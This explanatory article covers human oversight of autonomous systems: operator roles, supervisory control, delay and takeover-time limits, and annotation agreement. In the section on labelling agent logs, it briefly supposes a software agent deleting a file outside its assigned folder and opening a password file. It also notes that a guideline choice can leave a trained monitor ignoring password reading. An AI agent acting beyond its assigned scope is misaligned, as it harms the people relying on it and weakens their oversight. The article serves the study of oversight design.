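# Human-in-the-loop control of autonomous systems: what the operator does in training, supervision and accountability

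## Where people are placed in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out without step-by-step instruction. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and software agents (programs that use a language model to do multi-step jobs, such as writing and testing code). Human-in-the-loop control is a loose term for giving people a fixed task in training or running such a system. An *operator* is anyone with such a task, from a data labeller to a safety driver. The developer is the organization that builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use. An operator may work for either of them or, like the owner of a partly self-driving car, for nobody.

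An operator's place in the system determines much of what they can do. Someone who labels photographs months before a delivery robot leaves the factory has time to think but can't see the street the robot will cross. Someone watching the robot as it crosses can see what is happening, but may have only a second to act. If the robot hits a cyclist, both had a part in the outcome, and it is hard to tell which of them, if either, could have prevented it.

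### The control loop and the people around it

A robot that carries groceries along pavements repeats the same cycle many times a minute. Its cameras and distance sensors measure the surroundings, its software estimates where the kerbs, people and cars are, a planning program picks the next movement, and the motors carry it out. The sensors then measure the result, which begins the next cycle. Engineers call this a control loop, and in ordinary conditions it runs without human help.

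Some operators work before the robot goes out. Annotators outline pedestrians and kerbs in recorded images, and the software learns to recognise them from these labels. Raters compare the system's outputs, such as two recordings of a road crossing, so that training can favour the better one. Someone also has to set the top speed and list the permitted streets.

Once the robot is moving, a supervisor may watch it on a screen, either alone or alongside a dozen other robots, and stop it if something looks wrong. An approver may have to consent before it crosses a busy road. A remote assistant deals with exceptions, which are cases the robot's software passes to a person. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the pavement, the robot stops and sends a request, and the assistant marks a way round. An intervention is any act that changes, blocks or stops what the system is doing, and a takeover is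 an intervention in which the operator assumes direct control. Afterwards an auditor reads the logs for near misses, and if the robot has injured someone, somebody has to answer for it.

The supervisor works in a tight loop, with seconds or less to respond, so human reaction time and attention put hard limits on what the supervisor can do. The auditor works in a slow loop of days or weeks and usually judges many cases together.

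### In the loop and on the loop

People use "human in the loop" for nearly all of these positions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, criticize this broad usage. They point out that computer scientists apply the phrase both to an annotator whom a learning program queries for labels and to a manager who could in theory override an automated hiring recommendation. They propose describing a person's role by cause and effect instead of by a place "in" or "on" something. In practice, their test comes down to what happens if the person contributes nothing.

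A person is in the loop if the process produces no result without their contribution, as with the approver at the busy road. Baum and Laux call such a contribution constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its result without them but they could have prevented, changed or overridden it, as with the supervisor at the screen. Baum and Laux call this contribution corrective and compare it to a switch.

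The test applies to one process at a time, so the same person can be in the loop for one process and not for another. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that needs the driver's confirmation for every lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The driver has no live role in braking, though a person who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand still has some control over them. Baum and Laux confine their definitions to systems in operation, but the same test can be applied to people who work on a system earlier. A labelling process produces no labels without its annotators, so they are in the loop of training, even though the finished robot runs on the street without them.

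Corrective control has three modes, which differ in when the person acts. A *synchronous* supervisor can still change the decision at hand. An *asynchronous* supervisor reviews past operation and can change only future behaviour. An *anticipatory* supervisor sets limits before the system runs and revises them with experience. Baum and Laux class a review as synchronous even if a bank holds its automated decisions overnight and releases them after the review, because the reviewer can still act before a decision takes effect.

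*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the asynchronous mode. The study followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant talked with 159 students, and each tutor had to review at least five of the logged conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. Students had already read the assistant's answers before a tutor reviewed them. The tutors' comments changed the assistant only once in that time, because the lecturer first wanted to know how good the comments were.

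Baum and Laux treat human oversight as corrective, meaning that an overseer monitors a process from outside and steps in when necessary. A person whose click the process needs in order to continue is a constitutive part of it and so is not overseeing it. Baum and Laux add that requiring human approval guarantees very little, because someone who must approve every decision and does so by habit meets the definition of a human in the loop but reduces no risk. An overseer in their sense must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the AI system's risks substantially.

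The example of habitual approval shows only that being in the loop is not enough for oversight, which few would dispute. An approver who reads each request and refuses the dangerous ones could still be overseeing. Baum and Laux reply that one person may hold both roles, in which case the checking is part of the overseer's role. They regard the combination as a hazard because it brings conflicts of interest and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking), and they recommend a second overseer at a greater distance. That advice holds whether or not approving requests counts as oversight. They acknowledge that a switch also has a weakness, since the supervisor must stay vigilant without having anything to do.

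### Aviation, weapons and machine learning

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish three traditions of its use. In aviation, the human in the loop has to prevent unintended harm by an automated machine. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; a weapon has a human in the loop if someone must initiate the attack and a human on the loop if someone can abort it. This distinction is directly relevant to whether a use of force is lawful, and the demand for "meaningful human control" is part of the same debate. In machine learning, the person provides training material, and the loop is the process by which labels and corrections improve the model.

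Mitchell and colleagues observe that the user of a software agent now does all of these different jobs at once. Suppose a programmer sets an agent to tidy up a code base. The agent's software asks for permission to run a command, which makes the programmer an authoriser. The programmer is also supposed to notice that the command would delete the wrong folder, and the agent's developer may use the programmer's answer to train the next model. The programmer also wants the code base tidied, and so has a personal interest in saying yes. Their position paper defines the human in the loop broadly, as anyone who takes an active part by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. This definition fits current usage well enough, but a deployer can't use it to determine whether the system will stop if the person falls asleep.

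### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Engineers had a theory of the supervisor's job long before there were software agents. Much of it comes from Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who worked on machines in places that people could not easily reach. A person who steers a robot arm in space through a delayed signal sees each movement late, and has to move a little, wait, look and move again. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes a way to avoid this, in which the machine closes its own control loop on the spot, using its own sensors. The person sends it goals, constraints, plans and orders, and gets back reports of progress and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. This also helps when there is no delay, because the machine can react to a slipping object faster than a distant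 person can.

Sheridan calls this supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine experts, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define it by the computer between the person and the process. The operator sets the initial conditions, monitors, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while the computer controls the process continuously. Power plants and modern aircraft already worked this way, and the experts found that designers knew little about how errors arise between supervisor and machine.

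The supervisor's roles are planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. For a fleet of delivery robots, planning means deciding where and when they may drive, and teaching means turning that decision into instructions the software can use. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* gives the example of pilots, who do something similar when they program an aircraft instead of flying it continuously. Monitoring and intervening take place while the robots are out. Learning is slower, with the supervisor using one day's experience to plan the next. In *Automation*, a short undated statement, Sheridan calls teaching "programming" and lists diagnosing problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis deserves to be listed separately because a supervisor who sees that a robot has stopped still has to find out why before choosing a remedy.

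How much of the work the machine takes over is a separate matter, usually measured on a ten-level scale that derives from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the condensed form that later authors usually print, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers the full set of options at level 2, a selection at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own program determines that it should. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

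A single number describes a whole machine poorly, so the version of the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 rates each stage of the work separately. The main criticism still applies. Baum and Laux object that the scale ranks degrees of machine authority without marking the change in kind between level 5, where the machine waits for a person's approval, and level 6, where it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. If the grocery robot is at the kerb while its supervisor is busy with another one, at level 5 it stays there and the groceries arrive late. At level 6 the supervisor's inattention becomes dangerous, because the robot drives into the road when the time for a veto runs out, even though nobody has looked. Baum and Laux offer their distinction as a complement to the levels, and a designer needs both, since robots at levels 6 and 10 differ a great deal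 although neither waits for approval.

### Two layers and a second loop

The definition of supervisory control covers the exchanges between a computer and one or more operators. Hospitals, airlines and robot fleets also have to divide the work among people with different duties. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for that situation. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar, and the paper's twenty authors include Baum and Laux.

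One framework divides an autonomous system and the people around it into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work itself, the AI system, the people (if any) who do the work with it, and their organisation's rules and resources. The oversight layer contains the people whose assigned duty is to reduce the risks of that work, along with their tools and their own organisation. In one example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The tool and the radiologist who reads its output belong to the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. The layers consist of roles, so the first radiologist also enters the oversight layer when they notice that the tool is wrong and override it.

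Oversight then runs as its own control loop around the task. The overseer monitors the task layer, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides whether to intervene, and then monitors the effects of that decision. Gaube and colleagues break these steps down further, which helps identify what went wrong after an accident. Monitoring can fail because the relevant sign never reached the overseer, or because the overseer did not notice it or misread it. Intervention can fail because the overseer lacked the authority or the skill, or because no workable action was available. "The operator missed it" can describe several of these faults, and better training fixes only some of them.

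The same loop runs at three levels:

- *Real-time* oversight acts on single outputs before they do harm, as when the radiologist corrects a report on one patient.
- *Systemic* oversight looks at many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. A clinical safety officer might find that the tool's accuracy is drifting, and a developer might retrain it.
- *Compliance* oversight enforces law and contract. Gaube and colleagues describe it as real-time monitoring, although their own example, a compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining, would move a good deal more slowly.

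An overseer at one level can pass a problem to an overseer at another. This matters because a radiologist can repeatedly override a tool without anyone repairing it.

Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who makes which decisions revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. That finding is useful, but the trials did not measure whether an organisation that adopts the framework prevents more harm, which is the standard of effectiveness in Gaube and colleagues' own definition of oversight. They also warn that bad design can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it. Whether this has happened in a given case depends on what reaches the operator, what the operator can send back, how quickly, and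 with what authority.

| Operator | What reaches the operator | What the operator can send back | Usual response time | Authority held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Recorded images, text or sensor data, with instructions | Labels | Minutes to days; no effect before the next training run | None over the running system; influences what later versions recognise |
| Rater | One or more outputs of the system | Scores or preferences | Minutes to days; no effect before the next training run | None over single actions; influences which behaviour training favours |
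| Supervisor | Live video, maps and alerts, or the view through the windscreen | A correction, a stop or a takeover | Seconds or less in a vehicle; up to minutes with a slow-moving fleet | Can change or stop an action; the system carries on if the supervisor does nothing |
| Approver | A proposed action or a finished piece of work | Consent, refusal or a request for changes | Seconds to days, while the process waits | Can withhold consent, without which nothing takes effect |
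| Remote assistant | A request for help, with camera views or a description of the case | An answer or a suggested path; in some systems a takeover | Seconds to minutes, usually while the system waits | Covers only the case in the request |
| Auditor | Logs, incident reports and figures on many cases | Findings, new limits, or an order to retrain or suspend the system | Days to months | Covers future operation; cannot undo past actions |

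## How the speed of the loop limits the person

An operator can prevent a harm only if the whole response finishes before the harm arrives. The person has to notice a sign of trouble, work out what it means, decide what to do and do it, and then the system has to respond. Written as a rule:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + system's response time < time until the harm

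Suppose a delivery robot rolls towards a busy road at 1.5 metres per second, and its supervisor can first see that something is wrong when the robot is 6 metres from the kerb, which leaves 4 seconds to stop it. The supervisor takes 1 second to notice, 1 to understand, half a second to decide and half a second to press the stop button. The signal and the brakes take another half-second, so the robot stops with half a second to spare. If the supervisor is looking at another robot's camera feed and notices one second later, the robot stops in the road, even though the supervisor is just as skilled and makes the same decision.

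### Steering through a delay

The rule above suits a single response, such as pressing a stop button. Steering is a continuous series of responses, and each correction changes what the driver sees next, so a late correction can cause the next error.

The standard account of this limit is the crossover model of the American engineer Duane McRuer, described in his 1974 monograph with Ezra Krendel for AGARD, NATO's advisory group for aerospace research. In one set of experiments, a flight instructor watched an error on a screen and moved a small stick to cancel it, while a computer simulated different kinds of vehicle. When the stick set the vehicle's rate of turn, roughly as a steering wheel does in a car, the instructor's movements were almost a scaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds. When the stick set an acceleration, the instructor had to respond to how fast the error was changing,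 and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds. The combined behavior of person and vehicle stayed much the same even though the instructor responded differently to each vehicle.

The model describes that combined behaviour. The vehicle moves to reduce the error at a rate equal to the error one delay earlier, multiplied by a constant called the crossover frequency, in radians per second. A higher crossover frequency means faster correction. The loop cancels most of a disturbance that changes more slowly than the crossover frequency, but has little effect on one that changes faster.

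Corrections that lag half a cycle behind a swing push the vehicle further the wrong way. In the crossover model, a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) goes on the vehicle's own gradual response, which leaves another 90 degrees for delay to use up. What remains is the phase margin:

phase margin in degrees = 90 − 57.3 × crossover frequency × delay

A driver who corrects at a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds has a phase margin of about 38 degrees. If a network adds 0.2 seconds of delay, the margin falls to about 4 degrees, and the vehicle sways from side to side for a long time after every disturbance. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the limit on extra delay as the phase margin, in radians, divided by the crossover frequency. For this driver, the limit is about 0.22 seconds, beyond which the swings would not die out.

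The driver can get the original margin back by correcting more gently, which lowers the crossover frequency to 1.8 radians per second, but the vehicle then strays further from its path. In McRuer and Krendel's approximation for slowly changing disturbances, the typical error is inversely proportional to the crossover frequency, so this driver's error grows by two thirds.

| Total delay | Margin at 3 rad/s | Crossover frequency that keeps a 38° margin | Typical error at that frequency |
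|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (driver alone) | 38° | 3.0 rad/s | 1.0 (baseline) |
| 0.5 s (0.2 s of network delay) | 4° | 1.8 rad/s | 1.7 times as large |
| 0.7 s (0.4 s of network delay) | Below zero: the swings grow | 1.3 rad/s | 2.3 times as large |

*A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) explains that the delay in the model covers transport delays as well as the lag of nerves and muscles, so network delay can be added to the driver's own. The model's main weakness as a guide to driving is that its operator sees only the present error. On a clear road, a driver who sees a bend coming can begin to turn before any error appears, and so should do better than the table suggests. The driver gets no such warning when a child runs out from between parked cars.

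Aircraft have gone into oscillations of this kind with skilled pilots at the controls. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) calls them aircraft-pilot coupling and traces the simplest cases to a pilot and an aircraft that both behave nearly linearly, as the crossover model also assumes. Pilots can adapt to a sluggish aircraft up to a point, but McRuer and Krendel warn that the effort leaves them with less capacity to handle the unexpected.

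### What delay does to remote driving

The last row of the table is realistic. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment with a gaming wheel and pedals, a camera on the vehicle and a real wireless network. Commands took about 0.1 seconds to reach the vehicle, and the return path took about 0.3 seconds. A driver who made quick corrections, as in an ordinary car, would make such a vehicle swing more and more widely.

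The vehicle's machinery also adds delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a trial over a 5G mobile network in which the delay between a steering command and the vehicle's response was usually low but at times reached 0.75 seconds. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. In 0.75 seconds, a vehicle travels about 4 metres at 20 km/h and more than 10 metres at 50 km/h.

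A varying delay is worse than a small constant one, according to earlier work summarized in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). This is plausible because a driver can learn to allow for a constant lag, but not for one that triples without warning. The average delay is therefore a poor basis for approving a remote-driving service, and its operator would want to know the worst delays on the actual route.

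A faster network would not solve every problem with remote driving. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) examined 183 cases in Las Vegas in which a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance, and it recommends targeted training. Companies also want to use remote driving as a fallback when the software in an empty car can't resolve a situation. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes network delay as a fundamental limitation of that plan.

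These limits are a strong reason for remote operators to give instructions instead of steering, as in Sheridan's supervisory control. Half a second of network delay then adds only half a second of waiting, and the vehicle remains stable. However, the instruction must still be valid when the vehicle acts on it, so the vehicle must be able to brake by itself if a cyclist gets in its way in the meantime.

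### How long drivers take to take over

A driver inside a partly automated car is not slowed by a network, but may be reading when the car signals for a takeover. Researchers call the time between this signal and the point at which the automation reaches its limit the *time budget*. The *takeover time* is how long the driver takes to intervene. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, call the time budget minus the takeover time the *takeover buffer*, which is negative if the driver intervenes too late.

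*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence on takeover times. It covers 129 studies and 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each condition. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h a car travels about 91 metres in that time, before the driver's braking or steering has any effect.

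The averages from different experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do, and the slowest drivers are the most likely to be involved in a crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results can't be used to determine a safe time budget.

By comparing conditions within the same experiments, they could estimate what makes drivers slower:

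- Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average. Looking at a mounted screen added only 0.29.
- Drivers took about 1 second longer at their first takeover than at their second.
- A request that drivers could only see took 1.41 seconds longer to produce a response than one they could hear, and the same was true in comparison with one they could feel as a vibration. Five or fewer studies support each of these figures.
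- A longer time budget added 1.35 seconds.

A longer takeover time can be a sign of a better takeover, because drivers with more time check their mirrors and settle into their seats before they intervene. A very short one may mean that the driver stamped on the brake in a panic. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious.

Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can be hurt, and only five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages exclude drivers who never responded, which makes the published times too short. Most of the experiments also gave participants practice by testing them more than once, while the owner of a reliable car might go months without a takeover.

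A newer review of 100 articles by Liang and colleagues supports the concern about averages, finding that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. They also calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, well below the simulator figure. The two sets of drivers and situations may differ in much more than the use of a real car, so the lower mean doesn't establish that ordinary drivers are this quick.

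When nothing is urgent, drivers vary widely in how long they need to take control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton observed 26 people in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour, with and without another task to do, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Claims Journal (2017) reports that these drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At that speed, the car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest response.

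Experiments commonly use a time budget of 7 seconds, but the studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend anything from 5 to 15. A fixed budget suits some situations badly, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the road. A simulator study of this idea, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), put drivers through nine takeovers in different traffic and with different distractions, and asked after each how many seconds more or less they would have wanted.

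### Hands on the wheel before the road makes sense

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals, so it is a poor measure of whether the driver understands the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding separately in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated motorway scenes from the driver's point of view, each lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each scene, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

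The participants' maps improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds and then levelled off, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who has just taken over may know that a car is in the next lane but not how quickly it is approaching, which matters most for a lane change. The participants were young and only had to watch and remember. Someone who also has to steer could be slower, though a driver doesn't need to memorize every car to avoid one.

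In one simulator study cited by Lu and colleagues, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers resumed control from automation 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard, while a comparison group drove throughout. The drivers who had been relying on automation needed at least 8 seconds' warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had been driving.

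| What the driver has achieved | Time needed | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up from the other task | 0.5 s | 17 m |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 50 m |
| Checked the mirrors | About 3 s | 100 m |
| Understood where the surrounding cars are | 7–12 s | 233–400 m |
| Become as good at spotting a hidden hazard as someone already driving | At least 8 s | At least 267 m |
| Fully steadied the car's movement | Up to 20–40 s | Up to 667–1,333 m |

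The times come from different experiments, so they don't show how a single driver recovers over time, but the gap between the second and fourth rows is still too large to dismiss. A car that switches its automation off as soon as it detects hands on the wheel may be handing control to someone who doesn't yet understand what is happening on the road. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measures reaction time and also uses questionnaires and eye movements to measure awareness, which is a better test of readiness than reaction time alone.

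### Errors that stand until the next review

In a slow loop, the reviewer has plenty of time to think, but the system continues to act while the reviewer is away. The number of wrong decisions that can build up is easy to calculate:

errors standing just before a review = decisions per day × share that are wrong × days between reviews

A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day about benefit claims and gets 0.5% of them wrong produces 50 errors a day. Up to 350 errors are uncorrected at any time if people review the decisions weekly, and up to 50 if they review them daily. If the errors arrive evenly, the average number uncorrected is half the maximum. Errors also accumulate during the review itself. If reviewers need two days to find and correct a week's errors, up to 450 are uncorrected before the corrections take effect.

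A sudden fault makes the difference larger. If a bad software update raises the error rate to 5%, 3,500 wrong decisions could build up before a weekly review, compared with 500 before a daily one.

These figures assume that reviewers check every decision and catch every error. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 10,000 decisions takes 83 hours, or about one working day for ten people. Most organizations would check a sample instead, and errors outside the sample would remain. Even a full review that caught 80% of the errors would leave 10 a day uncorrected, or 300 after a month.

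The calculation also counts errors without measuring how quickly they do harm. A wrongly refused claim may do little damage if someone corrects it the next morning, but a family that needed the money for rent that night has already been harmed. When the harm is immediate, a later review can only improve future decisions, as with the tutors who reviewed the AI learning assistant.

### Buying time for the person

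Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that direct supervision is impossible because autonomous systems operate faster than people can react and make decisions that are hard to understand. Their point about speed is too general, since the time a person has to step in depends on how soon harm follows a decision, and designers can often change that. For example, a payment program can make a thousand decisions in a second and still be easy to supervise if no money leaves the bank until the next day.

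*Holding an action* puts a delay between the decision and its effect. An overnight hold on the benefit decisions would let reviewers correct the 50 errors before they affected any claimant, if the reviewers could find them in time, but the other 9,950 claimants would also wait. A deployer can make fewer people wait by holding only large or unusual payments, though small errors will then get through. If unread decisions take effect automatically when the hold ends, claimants whose decisions an overworked reviewer hasn't reached are not protected. If those decisions stay on hold instead, the queue grows.

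*Making an action reversible* lets it take effect at once but gives the person time to undo it. A software agent can move files to a recoverable folder instead of erasing them, and keep the old version of a program when it installs a new one. This requires storage and engineering work, and it protects only against errors that someone notices before the old copy expires. Some effects can't be undone. An agent can restore a deleted customer list, but if it has emailed the list to a stranger, deleting the sent message doesn't remove the stranger's copy.

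Capping the rate limits how much can go wrong before someone looks. If an agent may issue at most 20 refunds an hour and a person checks every hour, a fault can produce no more than 20 bad refunds between checks. The cap works even if nobody knows what kind of fault to expect. However, it also slows the agent down on a day when 500 customers have genuine claims. It doesn't prevent a single refund of a million pounds either, so the deployer would need to limit the amount as well.

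*Stopping or slowing to a safe state* gives the operator more time before the harm occurs. Liang and colleagues describe cars that start slowing when they issue a takeover request. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h issues the request 233 metres from a blocked lane, which it would reach in 7 seconds at that speed. If it immediately starts braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it takes 10 seconds to reach the blockage and arrives at 48 km/h. Braking at 2.4 metres per second squared would stop it just before the blockage, even if the driver never responded.

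Stopping has its own risks, since a car stopped in a motorway lane or a delivery robot stopped on a crossing is an obstacle to others. False alarms also do more harm if each one stops the vehicle. Some systems have no safe state within reach. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a software agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. The developer of such an agent has to divide the job into steps that each end in a working state, so that the agent has a safe point at which to stop when a person tells it to.

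## Labelling examples and rating outputs

Annotators and raters have time to think, but if a developer trains a system on a wrong label, every copy of the system can repeat the mistake. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) credits labellers with enabling self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians and chatbots to write natural-sounding sentences.

### Where misbehaviour gets its definition

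Misbehaviour is any action outside what a system's instructions, rules or the law allow, whatever its cause. An annotator labelling a thousand logs of a software agent's work can't apply that definition directly. Suppose the agent was told to tidy one folder. In one log it deletes a file in another folder, in a second it deletes a temporary file it created, and in a third it opens a password file without using the contents. Someone has to rule on each case, and the rulings go into a written guideline with definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases. A monitoring program trained on the labels learns the same distinctions. If the guideline classes reading a password without using it as harmless, the monitor will probably ignore agents that read passwords.

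Even a simple task needs many such rulings. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, sort 3,565 tweets into positive, negative, neutral, mixed and indeterminate. The guideline gave six worked examples for each category. For the hardest boundary, it told the students to label a factual statement about a bad event neutral and openly evaluative language negative. The students practised on 65 tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements before the main work.

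The developer also has to pick which examples to label. If one agent log in 500 contains misbehaviour, 1,000 logs drawn at random will include about two cases of it, too few to learn from. The developer can add logs that a keyword search or an earlier model has marked as suspicious.

Several annotators then label each example separately, because a person who can see a colleague's answer may follow it, and their agreement then proves little. When the labels differ, the developer can take the majority's answer, as Abdulmumin and colleagues did when two of the three students agreed. They left out the few tweets that got three different labels. Alternatively, a more experienced person can decide the disputed cases, which is called adjudication. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on guessing facts about speakers from what they say, an expert reviewed a set of disputed examples under a refined guideline.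 Disputes can also reveal gaps in the guideline, since two careful people who disagree may both have followed it.

To check annotators, the developer hides examples with known answers among the rest and counts how many each person gets right. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* with specialists who checked claims in AI-written research reports. A quarter of the claims were tests, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing some hidden ones. The researchers created most of the tests by introducing errors into sentences from real reports, which is much quicker than establishing from scratch whether a difficult claim is true.

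### Agreement beyond chance

The usual measure of whether two annotators apply a guideline in the same way is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two annotators label 100 agent logs as harmful or safe:

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 10 | 5 |
| First annotator: safe | 5 | 80 |

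They agree on 90 logs, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Each of them called 15 logs harmful and 85 safe. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on both labels together with probability 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

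The lower figure is the better measure of agreement here. The annotators agreed on only 10 of the 20 logs that at least one of them called harmful. Most of the 90% agreement came from logs that were plainly safe.

Kappa depends on how common each label is, which makes it hard to compare across datasets. If the annotators had agreed on 45 harmful and 45 safe logs, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.80. Abdulmumin and colleagues used a variant, Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels. On the 100 logs in the table, this variant also gives 0.80. Under the convention they cite, a value of 0.75 or above is "excellent", while 0.61 would fall one band lower. A reported kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also name the variant and give the label proportions.

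An overall agreement score can also hide a decline. On the Setswana tweets, kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh, although it was 0.76 for the whole dataset. Two of the three students gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which Abdulmumin and colleagues call autopilot labelling. The students' speed made no difference to their agreement on individual tweets, but they agreed more when they labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart.

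Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the timing effect to shared context and similar energy levels, and suggest that annotators finish each batch within a set period. Another possible explanation is that the students discussed their answers. Three students who reached the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together, and the labelling software hid their answers from one another but couldn't stop them talking. Agreement of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a task whose main boundary the researchers call ambiguous. If the students did talk, the early scores were too high and the later ones are the better guide to how well the guideline worked.

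### Combining labels that disagree

Majority voting works well if annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time.

Annotators who work from the same guideline are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose the guideline omits a case, so that everyone mislabels the same 10% of the examples. To keep each person's accuracy at 80%, let them make the rest of their errors independently. More annotators now help much less:

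| Annotators per example | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, half the errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% |

If annotators who are each right 80% of the time all made the same errors, their majority vote would also be right 80% of the time, however many people the developer hired, and kappa, which measures agreement, would be 1. Huang and colleagues therefore object to using agreement as a stand-in for correctness, since it can't reveal errors that every annotator makes.

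A majority vote also counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's errors from the labels alone, without any correct answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out its two repeating steps, which a program can start from the majority labels:

1. Treat the current estimates of the true labels as correct, and work out how common each label is and how often each annotator gives each label to each kind of example.
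2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every example. This probability is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by the chance that each annotator would answer as they did if it were the true one.

The program repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose the final estimates are that 15% of logs are harmful, that Ana flags 90% of harmful logs and 1% of safe ones, and that Ben and Carla each flag 50% of harmful logs and 10% of safe ones. Ana then flags a log that Ben and Carla pass. The weight for "harmful" is 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.034, and the weight for "safe" is 0.85 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.007. The probability that the log is harmful is 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.007), or about 83%, although the majority called it safe.

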